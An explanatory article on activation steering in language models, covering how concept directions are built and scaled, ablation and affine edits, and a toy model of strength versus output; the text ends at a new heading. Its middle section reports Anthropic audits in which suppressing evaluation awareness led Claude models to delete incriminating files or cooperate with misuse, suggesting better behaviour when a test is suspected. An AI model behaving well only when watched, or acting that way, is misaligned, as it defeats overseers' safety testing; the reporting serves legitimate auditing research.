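# Steering language models along concept directions: setting the strength, overshoot and feedback control

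## What a concept direction is and how its strength is set

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. The model's weights, the parameters learned in training, do not change, so removing the edit restores the original behaviour. Researchers have used the method to make models more or less sycophantic, to make them more or less likely to refuse requests, and to turn any conversation towards weddings. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of a model's activations. Steering moves the activations along one of these directions, and the move can be any size, which makes steering look like a continuous control.

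### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, which appears in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes a correction from the token and those before it, then adds it to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

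Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector added at a middle layer carries through to the end. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) splits the effect of this edit into two terms. The first is the added vector itself, which reaches the end unchanged. The second is the resulting change in what the later layers compute, which nobody can predict from the vector alone.

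### Finding a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. A researcher collects texts that show a concept and texts that do not, runs both through the model, and records the activations h at one layer:

d = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Whatever the two sets share tends to cancel. Dividing d by its own length gives a vector v of length 1, the concept direction.

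In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recounts how he and his colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022. They used an optimiser to find a vector for each sentence, then subtracted averages of these vectors to flip the sentiment of sentences. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a technique without an optimiser, which they named activation addition. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

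An estimate from one pair of words is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Later papers mostly cite this work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after the conference version.) Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and differed only in the answer letter at the end. The activations came from that letter's position. This method, called contrastive activation addition (CAA), became the standard starting point.

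Two directions labelled "calm" may be different vectors, because a direction depends on the examples used to compute it. The texts without the concept may show its opposite or be arbitrary. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, averaged activations over stories about one emotion, subtracted the mean across many emotions, and then removed the main patterns that also occur in emotionally neutral text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed across three models and changed only the texts and positions that supplied the activations, and steering success changed substantially. The strongest directions came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour.

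Sparse autoencoders are the other common source of concept directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers label each dictionary entry, called a feature, only after training, by looking at which texts activate it. They can add a feature's direction in the same way as a difference of means, or fix its coefficient at a chosen value, which they call clamping.

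A direction can also be used to measure how strongly a concept is present. The measurement, called the reading, is the projection of an activation h onto the direction v, written v·h. Panickssery and colleagues examined a reply to someone who wanted to break into a friend's Instagram account. They found that activations at words such as "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal direction, while activations at words describing the break-in pointed against it.

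### Adding the direction

The basic intervention is one line:

h becomes h + αv

Here α is the strength. Since v has length 1, v·(h + αv) = v·h + α, so the reading rises by α and every component at right angles to v stays the same at that layer. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whatever its starting reading. If the reading is typically 10 when a concept is clearly present, a strength of 8 raises one token's reading from 1 to 9, just short of that level, and another's from 9 to 17. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, because α alone may not determine how the model behaves. Ablation sets the reading to zero and affine edits set it to a chosen value, so the size of the change they make depends on the starting reading.

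A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert at every meal. With a multiplier of 2 on the sycophancy vector, the model called it a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declined to recommend the diet and warned about sugar and fat.

Steering also requires choosing a layer. It should be late enough for the concept to have formed and early enough for later layers to act on it. In Llama 2, activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through, often abruptly from one layer to the next. Panickssery and colleagues then tried every layer at α = −1 and α = +1, and the effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at 14 or 15 in the larger one. When they applied the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect fell steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already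 used the information by then. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly worked about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn that steering at the wrong layer can be worse than not steering.

Papers differ just as much in which token positions they steer. Turner and colleagues aligned their vector with the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered all positions of the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) specifies each choice. It adds a difference of means, scaled to length 1, at layer 40 and at every position, and uses a run at α = 0 as the control. Steering more positions increases the total push, as raising α does. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that steering every position limits how large the push can be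 before the text degrades, and that steering a few well-chosen positions might allow a better trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

### Why a strength of 2 is not always the same push

The size of the change that a given α produces depends on the vector it multiplies. Some researchers multiply α by the raw difference d, others by the unit vector v, and others by v times the length of a typical activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that papers conventionally report coefficients in raw units with no adjustment between models, even though larger models have longer activations.

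*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model with a fear direction. At the relevant layers, the average activation had a length of roughly 244 to 391, while the difference between activations for fearful and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59. A unit of steering strength based on the average activation would therefore be about seven times as large as one based on the difference. The study used the smaller unit because the larger one was expected to push activations far outside the range that occurred in training and produce broken text.

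Other groups scale the push by activation length and keep α small. Sofroniew and colleagues state strengths relative to the average activation length at the layer, so 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) averages activation length over the examples without the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push by the length of the activation it is added to and tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table applies these conventions to the fear example, using the middle of each range as the typical length, which is 46 for the difference and about 318 for the activation.

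| What α multiplies | Length of the push at α = 2 | Works that use this unit |
|---|---|---|
| The raw difference d | 92 | Turner and colleagues, *FearCaut-Qwen* |
| The unit vector v | 2 | *From Behavior to Mechanism* |
| v times the average activation length | about 635 | Sofroniew and colleagues, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* |
| v times the current activation's own length | about 635, varying by token | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* |

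A strength of 2 can therefore change an activation by anything from less than one per cent of its length to twice its length.

CAA sits between the first two rows. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours but left the differences between layers alone, since activations grow roughly exponentially with depth. They concede that this may have skewed their search for the best layer: a constant multiplier can be a relatively strong push at one layer and a weak one at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, keeps the rescaling and reports a second number beside α:

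η = length of the push / average length of an activation at that layer

For the raw difference in the table, η is about 0.29 at α = 2. Reporting η lets readers compare the size of the disturbance across layers and models. It doesn't show how large the push is relative to the concept's normal variation, which may cover only a small part of an activation's length. The raw difference gives that scale, so the most informative papers would report both η and the raw difference.

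*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that steering with sparse autoencoder features requires strengths of 8 to 14 in a Llama model but 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the two autoencoders' direction vectors, but its formula divides each direction by its length, which should cancel that difference. Longer activation vectors in the Gemma model seem a likelier cause.

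### Three questions inside "graded or binary"

Steering starts with a yes-or-no decision about whether to intervene, followed by a choice of how far to move the reading, which is a matter of degree. Whether the behaviour then changes gradually has to be tested by experiment.

CAA steers the model on every prompt. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative by Hedström and colleagues in which a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, predicts the model's error. The method steers only when the predicted error exceeds a calibrated threshold, and it steers more strongly as the predicted error grows.

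In nearly all of this work, the size of the change in the reading can be set on a continuous scale. Turner and colleagues presented this as an advantage over prompts, where a word is either present or absent.

Behaviour need not change smoothly as strength increases. In one example from Subramani, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" came back unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, then became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5 and stayed that way at 2.0. Part of such a jump comes from the measurement, because a different word's probability can rise for some time before the output changes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a concept's words may become more likely while remaining too rare to appear in sampled text. A response curve, which plots behaviour against strength, can therefore look abrupt when measured from text even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

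Increasing the strength also does not reliably increase the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues measured average probabilities of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 for the corrigible answer at multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, so the multiplier was a usable control for corrigibility. For the sycophantic answer, the probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy but adding it did not raise it.

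### What can overshoot

To overshoot is to go past the intended point, and in steering that can happen to the reading, the behaviour or a controller.

The reading overshoots when the push carries it past the value the researcher wanted, as with the token above that went from 9 to 17 where 10 was typical. A fixed strength makes this hard to avoid, because tokens start from different readings. Vogels and colleagues blame fixed strength for some of the damage that steering does to text, because too strong a push takes activations outside the range that occurs naturally with the target behaviour.

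Behaviour overshoots when the output itself changes more than intended. For example, subtracting a sycophancy direction to stop a model from praising bad plans might make it dispute good ones. If the same steering also makes the model worse at arithmetic, that is a side effect, because arithmetic wasn't the target.

Plain addition is open loop, because someone fixes α in advance and nothing corrects it. A closed-loop method measures the result and adjusts α to hold a reading or a behaviour at a set point. It may overshoot in the engineering sense, passing the set point for a few layers or tokens before it settles. Homeostatic control, which acts only when a quantity leaves an acceptable band, can overshoot in the same way once it acts. Even a controller that settles exactly at its set point may leave the behaviour too strong, if whoever chose the set point misjudged how behaviour depends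 on the reading.

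## Removing a concept completely or by degrees

Researchers use "removing a concept" for several different operations. Some lower every reading by the same amount, some shrink every reading by the same factor, and some set all readings to a single value.

Suppose v is a direction for formal language, and ordinary prose has an average reading of 1 along it. A token from a legal letter has a reading of 3, and one from a note to a friend has a reading of 0.5. A researcher wants to remove the formality from both.

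### Four operations on two tokens

| Operation | What h becomes | Letter, starting at 3 | Note, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, α = −3 | h − 3v | 0 | −2.5 |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | 0 | 0 |
| Partial ablation, λ = 0.5 | h − 0.5(h·v)v | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Partial ablation, λ = 2 | h − 2(h·v)v | −3 | −0.5 |
| Affine edit to the neutral value | h − (h·v)v + 1v | 1 | 1 |

Subtraction brings the letter's reading to zero. The note was already less formal than ordinary prose, so its reading falls to −2.5, which may be lower than natural text ever produces.

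Ablation removes the component along v, however large it is, so both tokens end at zero. Later layers can then no longer use this direction to tell the letter from the note. But ordinary prose has a reading of 1, so although ablation removes only what was there, it overshoots neutral and leaves both tokens less formal than ordinary prose.

Partial ablation multiplies each reading by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the letter's reading falls to 1.5, closer to ordinary prose, while the note's falls to 0.25, further away from it. No single λ brings both tokens to neutral, because the letter needs λ = 2/3 and the note needs λ = −1, which doubles its reading. The sign flips when λ exceeds 1, and at λ = 2 the letter's reading is as far below zero as it was above. That edit reflects the activation without changing its length, so a check on activation lengths would not detect it.

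The affine edit takes out the component along v and puts back the neutral amount. It erases the difference between the two tokens as thoroughly as ablation does, but leaves both where ordinary prose normally is. It also has a partial version, which moves each reading a fraction λ of the way to the neutral value n:

h becomes h − λ(h·v − n)v

At λ = 0.5 and n = 1, the letter goes from 3 to 2 and the note from 0.5 to 0.75. Both move towards ordinary prose without passing it, so this is a safer way to remove a concept by degrees when the neutral value is known. Clamping at a threshold, covered in a later section, would lower the letter to 1 and leave the note at 0.5.

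### Why zero need not mean neutral

Ablation treats a reading of zero as the absence of the concept. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* gives two reasons to doubt this. Most behaviours are usually present in a model to some degree, and typical activations often lie far from the origin, the point where every number in the vector is zero.

Ablation can be a much larger edit than it appears when ordinary text lies far from the origin. Suppose readings for formality averaged 40 in casual text and 43 in formal text. Ablating a typical formal token would move it by 43 units, more than 14 times the 3-unit difference between formal and casual text. This can happen because the formula for ablation doesn't account for where ordinary text lies.

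Arditi and colleagues (2024) introduced ablation to work on chat models by studying the direction associated with refusal. When *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* applied ablation to Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the model produced strings of numbers, symbols and word fragments. RWKV is a recurrent network, which carries a running state through the text instead of looking back at every earlier token as Llama does. The activations suggested that ablation was too strong for this model, though not for Llama 2. An affine edit on the same model gave coherent text, which suggests that the missing neutral value caused the failure. This result comes from one model, so it doesn't show how often ablation fails in this way.

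The paper's other objection is that ablation cannot set a degree of expression, so a researcher who wants a little formality has nothing to adjust. Partial ablation lets the researcher choose what share of the reading to remove, but the amount of formality left still depends on the original reading. Removing half leaves 1.5 from a reading of 3 and 0.25 from a reading of 0.5.

The affine method sets the amount directly. Let n be the average reading of examples without the concept and p the average of examples with it. The method gives every token the reading

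n + a(p − n)

where a is the setting. At a = 0 the steered activations have the same average reading as the examples without the concept, and at a = 1 the same average as the examples with it. With n = 1 and p = 3, a setting of 0.5 puts both the letter and the note at 2. The paper calls a method standardised if its setting fixes the behaviour whatever the prompt, and it found affine edits closer to this ideal than contrastive activation addition across ten models.

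Standardisation was incomplete. The prompt still had some influence on behaviour, and settings slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked better than 0 and 1. The vectors may have been imperfect, or a single direction may not have held all of the concept. In preliminary trials, a more sophisticated erasure technique called LEACE brought no improvement and often made control worse. Standardisation is also not always the goal. Addition keeps the difference between tokens, so it works better for someone who wants a model to lean towards formality but still write more formally to a court than to a friend.

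### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most important attempts to suppress a concept target evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Developers check models before release by putting them in invented situations, such as an office where they could delete evidence against themselves. Good behaviour in these tests is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being evaluated.

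An auditor can use steering to suppress a model's representation of being tested, then run the same test again and look for worse behaviour. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its model's capabilities and safety tests, gives a detailed example. During training, several internal features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. The finished model also often wrote that a scenario looked like a test.

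Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second said that it was talking with a user. Anthropic steered against one vector at a time, at every token position.

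Because this method used subtraction, it could push readings below neutral. Such readings have a meaning for the prompt pairs, since the opposite of "testing" is an ordinary conversation. A sparse autoencoder feature usually has no such opposite. Its coefficient is normally zero or positive, so subtracting the feature where it is inactive creates a state that the dictionary does not describe.

Anthropic's researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand. Weak steering had negligible effects and overly strong steering made the model incoherent, so they looked for the largest visible effect without significant degradation. They scaled all the feature vectors to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average activation length at the layer. They multiplied the prompt-pair vectors by a common coefficient, so these differed in length. They used a classifier to identify transcripts full of garbled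 text and excluded those from the analysis.

The main test used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, and it took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made such statements significantly rarer. When some vectors were suppressed, the model also took misaligned actions, at a maximum rate of 8 to 9 per cent. For most vectors, the rate was zero or between 1 and 5 per cent.

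Ten randomly chosen features, pushed as hard as the ten suspected ones, reduced the statements by less and produced no misaligned actions, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction was not enough to cause misconduct. This control is less suited to the vectors made from prompt pairs, because their lengths were not matched to those of the random features. If the 100 scenarios count as a random sample, finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. One or two cases from a single vector are therefore weak evidence, but eight or nine are much stronger.

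The effect depended heavily on the test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always said that it was being tested and never misbehaved. Suppression raised misaligned actions to a few per cent, or one to a few runs. On scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned testing only 10 per cent of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at zero under every suppression. Awareness may have mattered less there, or the model may behave well in such cases for other reasons.

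An earlier training snapshot of the same model reacted more strongly to steering. Almost every vector reduced its statements about testing to zero, and its misaligned actions increased more than the finished model's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained part of the improvement during training, while another part was independent of it. It also noted that the finished model, even with awareness suppressed, misbehaved no more than its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate on the 100 scenarios was about 11 per cent. But Sonnet 4 was not steered, and it may have behaved better than it otherwise would have because it suspected a test.

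Longer conversations needed a lower steering strength to avoid degradation. In 50 automated audits, in which another model played out a scenario over many turns, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-scenario vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were much larger than those of random features at the same strength. In these cases the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

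### The same method in later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 made the procedure more uniform. It used four prompt-contrast vectors, including one averaged from Hua and colleagues' (2025) set of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The researchers took each vector from every layer and scaled the whole set by one factor, so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average activation length in the middle layer.

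They then suppressed each vector at a strength of 0.1, or ten per cent of the activation's length, which was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise unusual output stayed negligible. Pushes at successive layers add up in the residual stream, so a strength of 0.1 across all layers can disturb the model more than the same strength at one layer.

Anthropic also improved the controls by replacing random features with contrasts between pairs of sentences unrelated to the concept under study, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The control vectors came from the same procedure as the vectors under study, so a difference in results is easier to attribute to what the vectors mean.

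Only one of the four vectors, the contrast between testing and conversation, had a marked effect in the automated audits. Suppressing it made the model mention testing less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts. Misaligned behaviour was then more frequent than in unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less frequent than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On separate tests of research sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, it stayed near zero with every vector, even where the model had largely stopped mentioning tests.

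An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave a similar result at the same strength. Anthropic used three new vectors, for recognising a test, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. All three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and the largest rise was again in cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, so the rise came from small changes in grading rather than serious cases.

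At a strength of 0.1, steering Claude Opus 4.6 almost eliminated spoken awareness of being evaluated in the blackmail scenario. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, which the model represents without putting into words, but the rate remained fairly high. Anthropic measured unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a tool that describes in words what another model's activations represent. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any one token suggested an evaluation.

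Some of that remainder may come from the counting rule. If the oracle wrongly reported an evaluation on 2 per cent of tokens, and its errors were independent, about 64 per cent of responses would count as aware even if none were, so the fall under steering is more informative than the level that remained. Still, the strongest steering that left the text intact probably suppressed the concept only partly, and stronger steering would have damaged the output before anyone could establish that the concept was gone.

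In newer models, spoken awareness is also an incomplete measure of whether a model is aware of being evaluated. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, but the model did not always voice it.

### A graded sweep in open models

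The Claude experiments mostly report one tuned strength per test. Heidari and colleagues tested a range of strengths in four openly available models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They built the direction from 16 pairs of prompts by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt suggested ordinary use, for instance by telling the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other suggested an evaluator. Positive strengths push towards ordinary use and negative ones towards evaluation. Heidari and colleagues steered one layer at a time, at strengths from −1.0 to 1.0 times the average activation length, in steps of 0.2.

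For each setting, the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. Another language model scored how much awareness of being tested each answer showed, from 0 (none) to 3 (a change of strategy). Steering towards the concept of evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was concentrated in a narrow band of layers.

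Steering towards ordinary use, which is the suppression an audit needs, did not consistently lower the score. The score had little room to fall, since at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored zero in a separate, unsteered run on prompts from the same benchmark. The sweep therefore shows that the direction can bring out talk of testing, but it is little evidence of how well graded suppression works. A test of suppression requires a model that often mentions testing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

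The models began to break down at large strengths in either direction. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at many combinations of strength and layer, and Heidari and colleagues left those out of the averages. Its remaining scores varied irregularly from layer to layer. So a strength that worked in one model could be unusable in another, even when the push was scaled to each model's own activations.

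The study also compared the reading along the direction with what the model wrote without steering. In each of six models, readings at the best layer separated test prompts from real user prompts better than chance. But for individual prompts, the reading hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and random directions reached similar values in most models. So if a model stops mentioning tests, an auditor cannot conclude that the reading has fallen, and a low reading does not reliably predict that the model won't mention them.

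### What an audit can infer when steering damages the model

The audit is meant to show what a model would do if it believed the situation was real. Suppression can show this only if it changes the model's picture of the situation and little else. Damage to the model's other abilities can distort the result in either direction. A model that reasons less well may carry out a harmful instruction it would otherwise have recognised, and so appear less aligned than it is. It may also fail at sabotage that takes several careful steps, and so appear more aligned than it is.

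One transcript from Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the effects of suppressing a concept are hard to interpret. In the scenario, company emails revealed that the assistant had shared proprietary material, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files unseen. Without steering, the model refused and did not mention a test. With the testing-versus-conversation vector suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. One interpretation is that the unsteered model refused because it recognized the test without saying so. However, the steered model did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual compared with its misbehavior without steering. Anthropic suggested that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

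Excluding garbled transcripts would not remove this one, because it was readable. Exclusion can also change the measured rate. Suppose steering garbles 20 of 100 transcripts, and 8 of the other 80 contain misconduct. The reported rate is 10 per cent, but the rate over all 100 scenarios could be between 8 and 28 per cent, depending on what the model would have done in the missing 20. Auditors should report how many transcripts they dropped at each steering strength, including for the random controls.

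Random controls make general damage a less likely explanation, but suppressing a concept could still damage one relevant skill. A feature for suspicious content may help a model recognise scams as well as tests. Anthropic acknowledged that considering whether a situation is a test may be part of how Claude Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse, including in real use. Suppressing the feature would then remove a skill that the released model still has, and the audit would overstate the risk. The rise in cooperation with misuse is equally consistent with the loss of this skill and with the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

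Ability tests can help show whether steering has broadly damaged a model. To see whether Claude Opus 4.6 had been deliberately underperforming, Anthropic tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology while suppressing evaluation awareness, and found no significant change in accuracy. The result is also evidence against broad damage at a strength of 0.1, but it's less informative about judgement over a long conversation, where the misconduct appeared. A closer check would be to give the steered model harmless tasks of the same length and form as the audit, including some where it has to notice a fraudulent request that is clearly not a test.

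Varying the strength would help too. Damage becomes a less plausible cause if misconduct appears at a low strength that leaves scores on those tasks unchanged. If misconduct appears only at strengths that lower the scores, the audit cannot show whether damage caused it. An affine edit would suit the question better than subtraction, because it could set the reading to its average in ordinary conversations. It would still require the right direction, and the Claude results vary considerably between vectors.

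When misaligned actions stay at zero after test awareness is suppressed, the result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or it may still have enough unspoken awareness to stay careful. The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.6 left both explanations open, because misconduct stayed near zero while the activation oracle still found frequent signs of awareness.

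Anthropic checked whether the activity of four awareness-related features predicted the model's behavior in 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention a test, feature activity distinguished aligned from misaligned ones slightly better than chance. Damage from steering cannot explain this link, but the features accounted for only a small part of the variation in misconduct.

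## How output changes as strength rises

Anthropic tuned its steering strengths by hand because weak steering had no visible effect and strong steering garbled the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what should happen in between by solving a very simple language model exactly, then looked for the same curves in real models. In their analysis, as strength rises, a single word usually becomes more likely and then less likely, even while the concept as a whole keeps becoming more likely. The model's predictions of ordinary text get worse from the start, but only slightly at first.

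### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, every token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. In the paper's example, lowercase letters form one concept, capitals another and Greek letters a third. A prompt contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from any concept. A token's probability depends only on whether the prompt belongs to the same concept, and it is higher when the prompt does. For example, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

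The model has no layers. It stores one activation h for each prompt, which training can set freely, and multiplies h by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The analysis also assumes perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities exactly match those in its data. This is achievable in a model this small, as a trial run reached a loss of 1.3318 when the lowest possible was about 1.3317.

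Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. A lie, for example, can use any words. Ignoring these complications lets them derive an exact formula for the effect of steering.

The push is α times the raw difference of means d. Because the logits depend linearly on the activation, adding αd raises each token's logit by αM(z), apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax. Here M(z) is the token's log-odds:

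M(z) = mean(log p(z) after prompts with the concept) − mean(log p(z) after prompts without it)

A token with high log-odds is much more typical of text with the concept than of text without it. The steered probability is then

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

In other words, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

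### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose we steer a model towards joy, and it has three possible next tokens after "I am". "Ecstatic", "happy" and "here" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and log-odds of 2, 1 and 0. At a strength of 1, the multipliers are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.74, 0.82 and 0.60, and dividing by their total of about 2.15 gives new probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28.

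| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "here" | Both joy words | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.35 |

"Happy" gains at first and then loses, although its multiplier never stops growing. It loses because the multiplier for "ecstatic" grows faster and the probabilities have to share a total of 1. The derivative of the formula shows where the turn comes:

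rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average log-odds at strength α)

The average is weighted by the steered probabilities, so a token's probability rises as long as its own log-odds are above the average. In the example, the average starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 at a strength of about 0.90, where the probability of "happy" peaks at 0.38.

Steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average log-odds always rises with strength. A token's probability rises while its log-odds are above this average and falls once the average has passed them. The token with the highest log-odds therefore becomes steadily more likely as strength rises, while the one with the lowest becomes less likely. Every other token's probability has a single peak. For some tokens, that peak is at a negative strength, so any positive strength makes them less likely.

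In the simplified model, tokens of the target concept have positive log-odds and all others have zero or negative log-odds. The other tokens therefore peak in probability at lower strengths and become less likely while the target's tokens are still becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this creates a useful range of strengths, where the output favours the concept but has not yet narrowed to a few words. At a strength of 3, the model writes "ecstatic" 86 per cent of the time, which would overshoot that range for someone who wanted it to be mildly cheerful.

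The strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt. If the prompt had given the three tokens starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, "happy" would peak at a strength of about 0.14 instead of 0.90. This is a reason to set the strength separately for each prompt, as some methods in a later section do.

### The concept as a whole

The combined probability of the two joy words rises from 0.17 at a strength of −1 to 0.99 at 3, without a peak. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model the target concept's total probability always rises with strength. The rise is S-shaped, slow at both ends and fast in the middle, and they express it using the hyperbolic tangent of a rescaled strength. They note that von Rütte and colleagues saw the same shape in experiments in 2024.

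The formula doesn't guarantee a symmetrical S, because any curve that stays between 0 and 1 can be written as a tangent of this kind if the strength is rescaled freely enough. The shape depends on the gap between the average log-odds inside the concept and outside it. If that gap stayed constant, the curve would be exactly logistic, which is the standard symmetrical S. In the example, the gap widens from 1.25 at zero strength towards 2 because "ecstatic" displaces "happy", so the curve approaches its ceiling a little faster than it left its floor.

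Output follows an S-shaped curve as α rises, which limits how useful α is as a continuous control. Raising α from −1 to 1 adds 55 percentage points to the probability of a joy word, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds about 6 and more than doubles the rise in loss.

The effect on other concepts depends on which tokens they contain. If a concept includes neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest, its probability falls to zero at both extremes of strength. (The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.) Park and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that concepts other than the target would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think that in practice a concept may stay constant if it is nearly at right angles to the steering direction, but will change if it shares much of its representation with the target.

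### The cost in predictive loss

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually came next, so a lower value is better. Near zero strength, the simplified model gives

rise in loss ≈ ½ × (variance of the log-odds) × α²

The variance is taken over tokens sampled from the unsteered model, then averaged over prompts. In the example, the mean of the log-odds is 0.5 and the mean of their squares is 0.7, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 and the loss rises by about 0.225α². At a strength of 1, this approximation is already somewhat low, giving 0.225 when the exact value is 0.27.

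The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible loss, so a small step in any direction barely raises it. But the concept's probability changes in proportion to α from the start, so weak steering can shift it with little added loss. At a strength of 0.1, the probability of the joy words rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and the loss rises by 0.0023. At a strength of 1, the probability rises about ten times as much, and the loss more than a hundred times as much.

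A direction that separates tokens sharply degrades the output more at a given α. Doubling every token's log-odds has the same effect as doubling α, and it quadruples the degradation when α is near zero.

### When the prompt stops mattering

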